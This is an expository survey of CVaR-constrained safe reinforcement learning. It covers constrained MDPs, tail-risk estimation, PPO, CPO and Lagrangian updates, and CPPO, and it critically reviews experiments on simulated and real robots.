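# CVaR-constrained PPO and trust-region methods in deep reinforcement learning

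## The constrained problem, tail averages and the two policy updates

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to undesirable events, such as a robot driving into a hazard, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Most methods limit the average cost over all attempts at the task. Methods with a constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, limit the average over only the worst attempts, say the 10% with the highest cost.

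Since 2020, researchers have added such constraints to two standard methods for training a neural-network policy, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust-region updates. Both learn only from experience that the current policy has just gathered. Each batch of this experience contains few bad episodes, so every method in this family uses an estimate or model in place of the true tail. Whether the trained policy meets the stated limit has to be checked separately by experiment.

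### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition and a distribution of starting states. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t \ge 0$ for each transition and a budget $d$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions; in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. One run of the policy, from a starting state to termination or a time limit, is an episode, with total reward $R$ and episode cost $C = \sum_t c_t$. The standard problem is

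$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a typical episode limit of 1,000 steps and a typical cost budget of 25. Its tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, the cost at each step is the number of safety violations. In the running tasks, each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, so the budget allows an average of 25 speeding steps per episode.

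Many papers discount the cost by multiplying $c_t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, before summing. Discounting keeps sums over endless episodes finite, but it changes what the budget means. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start. Papers also state the budget in different units, so a budget of 25 may not be the same requirement in two papers. Kim and Oh, in *TRC* (2023), write the limit on discounted cost as $d/(1-\gamma)$, which makes $d$ a level of cost per step, whereas Tetteh and Fleming apply $d$ to the undiscounted total of a finished episode. They note that the implementations they evaluate still train their value functions on discounted targets.

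### What the average can hide

A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean episode cost of 10, which is within a budget of 25. The average over its worst ten episodes is 100, four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming use this example to distinguish a limit on the mean from a limit on the tail average. More generally, if a share $p$ of episodes end in disaster and the rest incur no cost, a limit of $d$ on the mean allows each disaster to cost up to $d/p$, so rarer disasters can be larger. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, make the same point with 5% of episodes, where each bad one may cost twenty times the budget.

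Trained policies can also have a mean cost within the limit and a much higher tail average. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each of three policies trained with a standard mean-cost algorithm on a navigation task. The mean cost was 19, and the average of the worst tenth was 139. These figures are averages across the three training runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the mean limit. Despite this risk, the policies' return was only 2.9, while several other algorithms reached about 25, though at mean costs well over the budget.

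### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two quantities describe the expensive end of the cost distribution. The value at risk (VaR) at tail share $\alpha$ is the lowest level that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{\eta : P(C > \eta) \le \alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$. If $F_C^{-1}$ denotes the quantile function of the episode cost, then

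$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

With 100 sampled episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR estimate is the mean of the ten largest costs. CVaR here applies to the cost of the whole episode, judged from its start (static CVaR), rather than being reapplied at every step (nested CVaR).

Averaging over "the worst episodes" is awkward inside an optimisation, because which episodes count as worst changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this, for investment portfolios. They showed that

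$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary variable $\eta$ is a threshold, and the expectation measures by how much episodes overshoot it. To see why the minimum lands in the right place, raise $\eta$ by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount. The overshoot shrinks by the same amount in every episode that lies above $\eta$, so the second term falls by the share $P(C > \eta)$ divided by $\alpha$. The two effects cancel when exactly a share $\alpha$ of episodes lies above the threshold, which is to say at the VaR.

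The expression contains only an ordinary expectation, so it can be estimated from samples. The VaR need not be known beforehand, because the minimisation also finds it. Since the true CVaR is the minimum over $\eta$, any other threshold gives a value that is too high. A constraint on the expression therefore errs towards caution when $\eta is badly chosen, provided that the estimate of the expectation is sound. In finance, the joint problem in portfolio and threshold is convex, without false local minima, when the loss is convex in the decision. This advantage does not extend to a neural-network policy, because its cost is not convex in the network's parameters. Finding $\eta$ for a fixed policy is still easy, but the search over policies is no easier than before.

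Describing CVaR as "the mean cost beyond the VaR" is exact only for continuous distributions. Ties are common here because Safety-Gymnasium costs are whole numbers and many episodes may have a cost of exactly zero. In 100 episodes of the 90/10 policy, the worst 20% are the ten with cost 100 and ten of the ninety with cost zero, so the VaR is 0 and the CVaR is 50. Averaging all episodes at or above the VaR would incorrectly give 10, and averaging only those strictly above it would incorrectly give 100. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) gives the general definition, which includes only as much of the tied group as is needed to fill the share $\alpha$.

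### What a tail bound implies

A tail bound, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, implies that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes can have a cost above $d$. If more than a share $\alpha$ did, every episode in the worst share $\alpha$ would have a cost above $d$, so their average would also exceed $d$ and violate the bound. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) accordingly treats a CVaR constraint as a safe approximation of a limit on the probability of violation, or equivalently a limit on the VaR.

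The converse is false, as the 90/10 policy again shows. Exactly 10% of its episodes exceed the budget of 25, so it satisfies the limit on frequency at $\alpha = 0.1$, but its CVaR is 100. It would still satisfy the limit on frequency if each bad episode had a cost of a million, because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it.

A tail bound also keeps the mean cost at or below $d$, since the worst episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes together. Individual episodes can still exceed $d$. If five of the ten worst episodes cost 40 and the other five cost 5, their average is 22.5, so the policy satisfies the bound whenever $d$ is at least 22.5.

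Papers define $\alpha$ in two incompatible ways. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the tail share, so 0.1 means the worst 10%, and it has that meaning below. Rockafellar and Uryasev, Hou and colleagues and much of the financial literature use a confidence level instead (written $\beta$ in the 1999 paper), so 0.95 means the worst 5% and the factor $1/\alpha$ becomes $1/(1-\alpha)$. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, also use a confidence level, but they constrain the average of the lowest returns and have no separate cost. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, define CVaR with a confidence level but then describe it as the average of the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses, so the formula is a more reliable guide to a paper's convention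 than the description beside it.

### Advantages, surrogates and the PPO update

Oh's lecture slides list the possible constraints (an expectation, a risk measure such as CVaR, a probability of failure) separately from the ways of updating the policy (trust region, Lagrangian, interior point). This separation is useful because most CVaR methods take an update designed for expected cost and change its inputs.

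All these updates use the advantage function. For a policy $\pi$, the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Replacing reward with cost gives the cost advantage $A_C^\pi$, where positive values are bad. In practice a second network, the cost critic, estimates the values used to compute it.

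Advantages make it possible to assess a new policy $\pi'$ from data that the old one gathered. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward, an exact identity states that $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $A^\pi(s,a)$ over the states and actions that the *new* policy visits. Those states are not available before anyone runs the new policy. The surrogate therefore uses the old policy's states and reweights each recorded action by the probability ratio

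$$\rho = \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) explain in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the approximation is correct to first order around the old policy. It gets worse as the new policy moves away from the old one, so each update has to stay small.

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps updates small by clipping the ratio. It maximises

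$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

with $\epsilon$ often at 0.2, the value that Hou and colleagues use. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the new policy makes the action 1.2 times as likely as before, so the gradient no longer pushes. For an action with negative advantage the push ends at a ratio of 0.8. The minimum leaves mistakes uncorrected by the clip: if the policy has moved the wrong way on some action, the full gradient remains and pulls it back. PPO makes several passes over each batch in this manner. It needs only first-order gradients, which accounts for much of its popularity, but clipping merely removes the incentive to go further and sets no hard limit on how far the policy drifts.

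### Constrained Policy Optimization

Trust-region methods do set a limit. They restrict the new policy to those within an average KL divergence $\delta$ of the old one, KL divergence being a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, adds a cost constraint to this scheme. At iteration $k$ it looks for the policy that maximises the reward surrogate subject to

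$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where $J_C$ is the expected discounted episode cost. The left side of the cost constraint is the old policy's cost plus the predicted change.

Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of parameters is too expensive, so CPO linearises. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ the gradient of the cost surrogate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The practical update is

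$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta.$$

CPO approximates the cost constraint as a flat plane through parameter space and the trust region as an ellipsoid around the current parameters. It moves as far along the reward gradient as it can while staying inside the ellipsoid and on the safe side of the plane. For a single constraint, this step has a closed-form solution. Because the geometry is approximate, a line search then shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy the original surrogate constraints.

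Sometimes the plane misses the ellipsoid: the current policy is so far over budget that no permitted step is predicted to repair it. CPO then drops the reward from consideration and takes a recovery step,

$$\theta = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b,$$

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, when the update problem is feasible, one exact update can overshoot the budget by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. This bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ is about 1,400. The proof also leaves out the error from estimating costs and advantages with samples. Their experiments are better evidence for CPO.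 Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or gather apples while avoiding bombs, and CPO kept the constrained quantity close to the limit on all of these tasks. That quantity was an expectation, and on most tasks it included an extra safety margin, a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

### The Lagrangian alternative

The other common approach folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

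$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big).$$

After each batch, the algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ if the measured cost is above the budget $d$ and lowers it if the cost is below, for example by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda + \kappa(\hat C - d))$, where $\hat C$ is the batch average cost and $\kappa$ is a learning rate. The policy update barely changes. In PPO-Lagrangian, the combined advantage $A - \lambda A_C$ (up to scaling) replaces $A$ in the clipped objective.

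An adjustable weight is useful because good fixed weights are hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on the circle task with a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 produced policies with massive costs and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to collect reward. However, an adjustable weight can lag behind changes in cost. On the same task, their Lagrangian baseline stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and cost rose faster than $\lambda$ could follow. Starting with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ kept the simpler point robot safe but could badly reduce its return. CPO avoids the lag by computing its multipliers from scratch at every update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a Lagrangian policy may break its constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, and recommends further safeguards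 for physical systems.

A more basic defect for controlling the tail is that the multiplier responds only to the mean cost, as Tetteh and Fleming note. Two policies with equal means therefore produce the same violation, even if one costs 10 in every episode and the other is the 90/10 policy.

### The tail constraint before deep methods

Putting CVaR in place of the mean looks like a small edit, and Chow and colleagues had worked out most of what it involves before the deep methods appeared. They inserted the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression into the Lagrangian. With reward as the objective and $\alpha$ as the tail share, their problem reads

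$$\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\Big(\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] - d\Big),$$

where $C$ is the discounted episode cost. Each iteration generates $N$ new episodes with the current policy and uses them for three adjustments. The threshold $\eta$ rises if more than a share $\alpha$ of the episodes reaches it and falls if fewer do. The policy gradient gains a term that makes episodes above the threshold less likely, in proportion to their overshoot. The multiplier moves by the gap between the estimated CVaR and the budget. The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that $\eta$ settles fastest and $\lambda$ slowest, and each quantity can treat the slower ones as nearly constant.

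Under these conditions, Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. A robot with continuous joint angles violates the first assumption, so the theorem justifies the design of the later algorithms but does not guarantee that they converge.

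Their second contribution concerns critics. A critic learns the expected sum of per-step costs, but the overshoot $(C-\eta)^+$ is not such a sum, because whether a cost of 1 adds to it depends on the costs already incurred in the episode. Chow and colleagues therefore add to the state a number that starts at $\eta$ and decreases with each cost, with a rescaling for the discount. If the number is negative at the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ times the shortfall. With this enlarged state, the tail objective becomes an expected sum of per-step costs, which standard critics can learn. An optimal policy also needs to see this number, because two agents in the same physical state should act differently if one of them has nearly used up its allowance.

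Data remain scarce under all of these methods. PPO, CPO and the trajectory algorithm of Chow and colleagues are on-policy. They use each batch for one round of updating, with several passes in the case of PPO, and then discard it, because the surrogates hold only near the policy that produced the data. A batch of 20,000 steps contains twenty episodes of 1,000 steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the tail consists of two episodes, which determine the estimated CVaR and the whole tail term of the policy gradient. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the noise in such gradients can grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the constraint harder to learn from as well as harder to satisfy. Larger batches help but require proportionately more simulation. The alternative is to use the other eighteen episodes in the estimate as well, by assuming a shape for the cost distribution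 or training a critic to predict it, but the constraint then holds only to the extent that this model of the tail is accurate.

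## Learning the tail threshold inside PPO

The most direct way to put a tail constraint into PPO is to keep the sampled episodes as they are and learn the threshold $\eta$ by gradient descent alongside the policy. Ying and colleagues did this with CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization (CPPO), which is essentially the trajectory algorithm of Chow and colleagues with PPO's clipped objective in place of the plain policy gradient for reward. CPPO fits no model to the tail, so it uses the worst episodes in the current batch to estimate the worst that the policy could produce.

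### The constraint and its three gradients

CPPO constrains the lower tail of reward and has no separate cost. Let $D$ be the discounted return of an episode and $J(\pi)$ its expectation. CPPO maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to the average of the lowest share $\alpha$ of returns being at least a limit $\beta$. Treating $-D$ as the cost and $-\beta$ as the budget turns this into an ordinary tail bound. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and a multiplier, the problem becomes a search for a saddle point of

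$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = -J(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\Big(\beta - \eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - D)^+\big]\Big),$$

which the algorithm lowers in $\theta$ and $\eta$ and raises in $\lambda \ge 0$. (Ying and colleagues write $1-\alpha$ where $\alpha$ stands here.) The bracket is positive when the lower tail, as measured with the current threshold, falls short of the limit.

The threshold has the gradient

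$$\nabla_\eta L = \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(D \le \eta) - 1\Big).$$

If the share of episodes with returns at or below $\eta$ is less than $\alpha$, the gradient is negative and a descent step raises $\eta$. If the share is greater than $\alpha$, the step lowers $\eta$. Because the gradient is scaled by the multiplier $\lambda$, the threshold hardly moves when $\lambda$ is near zero, even if returns change a lot.

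For the policy, write $\xi$ for a trajectory (the states and actions of one episode) and $P_\theta(\xi)$ for its probability. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\,\Big(D(\xi) - \tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}\big(\eta - D(\xi)\big)^+\Big)\Big].$$

Each episode's weight is its return, minus a penalty if the return is below the threshold. The gradient of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the bracketed term in $L$, so $\lambda$ grows with the measured violation.

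In each iteration, CPPO generates $N$ trajectories, computes their returns and advantages, and updates $\eta$, $\theta$, $\lambda$ and the value network, in that order. It then resets $\beta$.

Ying and colleagues constrain low returns to make the policy more robust. They prove a bound on how much expected return can fall when the robot's physics change or its observations contain errors. The bound depends on the size of the disturbance and on the "value function range", the gap between the values of the best and worst states. For changed physics, it is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in transition probabilities times this range. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 198, so the theorem is more useful for motivating the constraint than for predicting the actual loss of return.

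Raising the value of the worst state would narrow the range, but that value is hard to estimate well. Ying and colleagues therefore replace it with the lower-tail average of the values of starting states. They then replace that average with the lower-tail average of returns, which is conservative because it is never higher. The first replacement is not conservative, because a policy can have good values at every starting state and a very low value in a state that it reaches only after a disturbance.

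### One update on ten episodes

Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and a batch has the returns 20, 40, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 105. The worst fifth is the first two episodes, which average 30, so the batch satisfies a lower limit of $\beta = 28$. Suppose also that $\lambda = 0.5$ and that the threshold is $\eta = 30$, slightly behind the improving returns. The learning rates are 4 for $\eta$ and 0.01 for $\lambda$, chosen for easy arithmetic, and every gradient uses the old values.

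| Quantity | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $\eta$ | 30 | $30 - 4 \times 0.5 \times (0.1/0.2 - 1)$ | 31 |
| Multiplier $\lambda$ | 0.5 | $0.5 + 0.01 \times (28 - 30 + 5)$ | 0.53 |
| Limit $\beta$ | 28 | $(20 + 40 + 70)/3$ | 43.3 |

Only one episode in ten lies at or below the threshold when two should, so $\eta$ rises. That episode falls 10 below the threshold, so the average shortfall over the batch is 1, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the 5 in the second row. The measured lower-tail average is $30 - 5 = 25$, although the true value for the batch is 30. CPPO therefore computes a violation of 3 and raises the multiplier even though the policy meets its limit.

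In the policy update, the episode with return 20 receives a penalty of $(0.5/0.2) \times 10 = 25$. Its net weight in the plain gradient is $20 - 25 = -5$, which makes its actions less likely. The episode with return 40 is also in the worst fifth, but it is above the lagging threshold, so it receives no penalty.

### A sign error in the listing

CPPO keeps the penalty term from the plain gradient and replaces the return term with PPO's clipped surrogate. Since $L$ contains $-J$, a descent step should use the tail term minus the gradient of the surrogate. Algorithm 2 in Ying and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign instead, which would lower the expected return if followed literally. The algorithm also adds the gradient of the value network's squared prediction error instead of subtracting it, which would make the predictions worse. The gradients in the main text are correct, and the reported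 returns would be hard to explain if the code had followed Algorithm 2.

A difference in scale matters more when reimplementing the method. The listing averages the surrogate over $N$ episodes and $T$ time steps but averages the tail term only over episodes. The gradient of $\log P_\theta(\xi)$ is a sum over the steps of an episode, so with 1,000 steps the tail term has 1,000 times the weight, relative to reward, that it has in the Lagrangian. An adaptive $\lambda$ can compensate in principle, but its value then loses its theoretical meaning.

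### A limit that moves with the policy

CPPO changes its tail bound $\beta$ during training, as the last row of the table shows. Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed $\beta$ makes no sense while the policy is improving. They set it to the average return of the worst $K$ of the previous $N$ episodes, where $K/N$ is larger than the tail share in the constraint. The example uses $K = 3$.

Because this average includes some better episodes, the new limit is at least as high as the lower-tail average of the batch that produced it. If the next batch had the same returns, CPPO would measure a violation of 17.8, of which 13.3 is real and the rest comes from the lagging threshold. A policy whose returns have levelled off therefore keeps violating the constraint, and the multiplier keeps growing, unless the policy's lowest returns are all equal. A policy that collapses gets an easier limit in the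 next iteration. The rule steadily rewards a better tail, but its limit is not fixed in advance the way a cost budget is.

### The tail term outside the clipping

PPO weights each action's update by that action's advantage and stops changing the action's probability once it has moved far enough. CPPO's tail term instead penalizes every action in a bad episode equally, because the policy affects the trajectory's probability only through its actions, and the gradient of $\log P_\theta(\xi)$ gives them all the same weight. If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then falls, its good steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. The tail term also has no clip to limit the change and no probability ratio to correct it once the policy has moved away from the one that gathered the data.

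Repeated passes over a batch make this worse. Ying and colleagues built CPPO on OpenAI's Spinning Up code. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* lists PPO defaults of 4,000 environment steps per batch, episodes of up to 1,000 steps and up to 80 policy updates on each batch. Ying and colleagues do not state whether they kept these values. With these defaults, a batch could contain as few as four full episodes, and the worst tenth would be less than half an episode.

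### Why a lagging threshold errs towards caution

In the example the formula understated the lower tail of the returns. For costs, the corresponding error is to overstate the tail, and it always goes in that direction. Take any threshold $\eta$ and look only at the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. The overshoot $(C-\eta)^+$ is never negative and never smaller than $C - \eta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - \eta\big).$$

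Dividing by $\alpha$ and adding $\eta$ to both sides gives

$$\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

The size of the error depends on which side of the VaR the threshold lies. The slope of the formula in $\eta$ is $1 - P(C > \eta)/\alpha$, which lies between $1 - 1/\alpha$ and 1. A threshold above the VaR therefore overstates the CVaR by at most its distance from the VaR, while one below can overstate it by up to $1/\alpha - 1$ times that distance, or nine times when $\alpha = 0.1$. While costs fall in training, a lagging threshold is too high and the error is mild. When costs jump, as they did for Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot once it learned to run, the threshold is suddenly too low and the estimate can be far too high.

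A conservative estimate of the lower tail does not guarantee a useful correction. If $\eta$ had been 15 in the example, below every return in the batch, the formula would have given a lower tail of 15 and the multiplier would have risen sharply. But no episode would have fallen below the threshold, so the policy would have received no tail gradient until $\eta$ rose above the lowest return.

A threshold can also stay fixed for good. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tune language models by supervised learning and limit how much worse the model may become on a set of safety examples. With $\Delta$ for the loss of quality on one example, they require that

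$$\text{the average of } \max\big(1 + 10(\Delta - 0.1),\,0\big) \text{ be at most } 0.05.$$

Dividing both sides by 10 and then by 0.05 gives the tail formula with $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0$ and a limit of 0.1. The constraint is therefore a conservative bound on the worst 5% of examples, and the method has no threshold to learn. However, the bound may be much stricter than necessary if the true VaR is far from zero.

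All of this assumes exact expectations. A batch gives only an estimate, which can fall below the true CVaR even when $\eta$ is badly chosen. If one episode in a hundred is a disaster, about 90% of ten-episode batches contain none, and the estimate is then the same as for a policy that never has disasters. Choosing the best $\eta$ on the same batch makes the estimate more optimistic still, because $\eta$ is fitted to the episodes that happened to be sampled. Tangri and Calliess put the effective sample size of a CVaR estimate at $\alpha N$ episodes, which is only one for a batch of ten with $\alpha = 0.1$. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge the same weakness in their minibatches and suggest tightening the constraint by a small buffer.

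### Returns and robustness in MuJoCo

Ying and colleagues tested CPPO on five locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten random seeds for each algorithm and task. The comparison includes vanilla policy gradient (VPG), which has no clipping, and PG-CMDP, an earlier CVaR method by Chow and Ghavamzadeh, which Ying and colleagues adapted to use a neural-network policy. The table shows the mean return and one standard deviation.

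| Task | VPG | PG-CMDP | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 ± 0 | 7 ± 4 | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 ± 531 | 929 ± 563 | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 629 ± 229 | 597 ± 220 | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 48 ± 11 | 55 ± 19 | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 888 ± 210 | 1,039 ± 21 | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO has a higher mean than every other method on every task, including the trust-region method TRPO. Its lead over PPO is convincing only in Swimmer, where it is about four times the standard error of the difference. On the other four tasks, the lead is at most about one and a half standard errors. Most of CPPO's advantage over PG-CMDP must come from PPO, since PG-CMDP also penalises the tail but does only about as well as VPG. The best hint that the tail term has its own effect is in Hopper, where the spread between CPPO's seeds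 is less than a fifth of PPO's.

To test robustness, Ying and colleagues changed the trained robots' body mass in every task except Ant and, separately, added Gaussian noise to the observations. All algorithms lost return as the disturbance grew. CPPO's lead was clearest in Swimmer and Hopper. With adversarial noise, which an attacker computes from the network's gradients at each step, CPPO also stood out in HalfCheetah. VPG and PG-CMDP lost little under either disturbance. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the small range of the two algorithms' value functions, which here means their policies had little return to lose.

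None of these experiments tests a tail bound. Ying and colleagues report average returns with and without disturbances, but they do not report lower-tail averages or compare them with $\beta$. Such a comparison would not have meant much, because $\beta$ changes with the policy. Evidence about CPPO under a cost limit has to come from later work, such as *TRC*, where Kim and Oh use CPPO as a baseline.

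### Clipping the tail term for a walking robot

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed. They start from the same Lagrangian, again with a constraint on low returns. They found that updating directly with the trajectory gradient was fragile, so they made three changes.

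They first gave the tail term a clipped surrogate of its own, which stands beside the usual one for reward. With $s = (\eta - D)^+$ for an episode's shortfall, $\rho$ for the probability ratio of an action and $\epsilon'$ for a second clipping range, the policy loss gains the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\, s,\;(1+\epsilon')\,s\big)\big].$$

Unlike CPPO's term, the ratio corrects for the policy's movement between passes. However, the clip as printed works on the wrong side. Training lowers this loss by making the actions of bad episodes less likely, and PPO's usual rule would stop lowering their probability once $\rho$ had fallen to $1 - \epsilon'$. The printed minimum removes the gradient only when $\rho$ has risen above $1 + \epsilon'$, which is when a bad action has become more likely and most needs correcting. The usual rule would replace the minimum with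 a maximum and $1 + \epsilon'$ with $1 - \epsilon'$. On the first pass, where $\rho = 1$, neither version changes the gradient, so a very low return still produces a very large penalty. Capping $\lambda$, as Zeng and Dixit also do, limits the penalty's size more reliably.

Second, Zeng and Dixit change how returns are computed. Thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, and waiting for every episode to end would waste time, so they cut each trajectory after a fixed number of steps and add the value network's prediction for the rest. This makes the tail look milder, even if the predictions are perfect. The prediction averages over possible futures, so it hides any bad luck after the cut. Ying and colleagues' theorem about starting-state values covers the extreme case, where the cut is at step zero.

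Third, Zeng and Dixit set their limit to 30% of the current VaR of the returns plus 70% of the previous limit. They intend this rule to keep the constraint active, because the VaR is at least as high as the average of the returns below it. Once returns level off, the policy will normally violate the constraint permanently, and $\lambda$ will rise to its cap. The method then in effect maximises expected return plus a fixed multiple of the lower-tail average, so the weight on the tail depends on the chosen cap.

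In simulation, 2,048 robots trained together for 30,000 steps, which took about 15 minutes. Over ten runs at $\alpha = 0.25$, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with a similar return. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge. The two methods differ in both the clipping and the shortened trajectories, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

Zeng and Dixit then trained policies at five tail shares from 0.05 to 0.75 and tested them and PPO under eight disturbances absent from training. With drifting noise in the velocity readings or delayed motor commands, the policy for the worst 5% had nearly twice PPO's mean return and lower-tail average. Small tail shares also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. A share of 0.25 did best with altered friction and with stale observations, while PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor gains.

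On a real Unitree Go2 robot, all policies succeeded on flat ground. The success rates on the two harder surfaces were as follows.

| Surface | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes could not climb the ramp. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and surface, but 15 trials cannot produce most of these percentages, so the exact counts are uncertain. With so few trials, only the largest differences are strong evidence.

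They also let the robot choose among the three policies as it walked, using a bandit algorithm, which tries each option and increasingly selects the one with the highest observed return. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the turf, it stopped using the policy for the worst 5%, which fell least often, because that policy earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation. It also shows how protecting the lower tail of reward differs from limiting a cost. If the reward penalises falls only lightly, a method that uses only reward may select a policy that falls more often.

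### Other ways to use the threshold with PPO

The method in *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse* (2023), designed for a communication network, comes closer to a limit on cost. It takes several gradient steps on the threshold before each policy step, which reduces the lag. It also uses no multiplier. The policy step raises reward if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, and otherwise lowers cost and ignores reward. This avoids a multiplier that adapts slowly or grows too large, but when the policy is near the limit, noise in the estimate can switch an update between raising reward and lowering cost. The method applies CVaR to a critic's cost predictions for states and actions. If the critic predicts averages, this tail reflects how average cost differs across states and actions but omits random variation in cost from the same state and action.

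*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) leaves PPO unchanged. A wrapper modifies the reward to include the risk measure and the constraints, and PPO trains on this reward while the multiplier and the CVaR variables stay fixed. Tail risk therefore affects the policy update through PPO's ordinary advantages and clipping, so the method needs no trajectory gradient.

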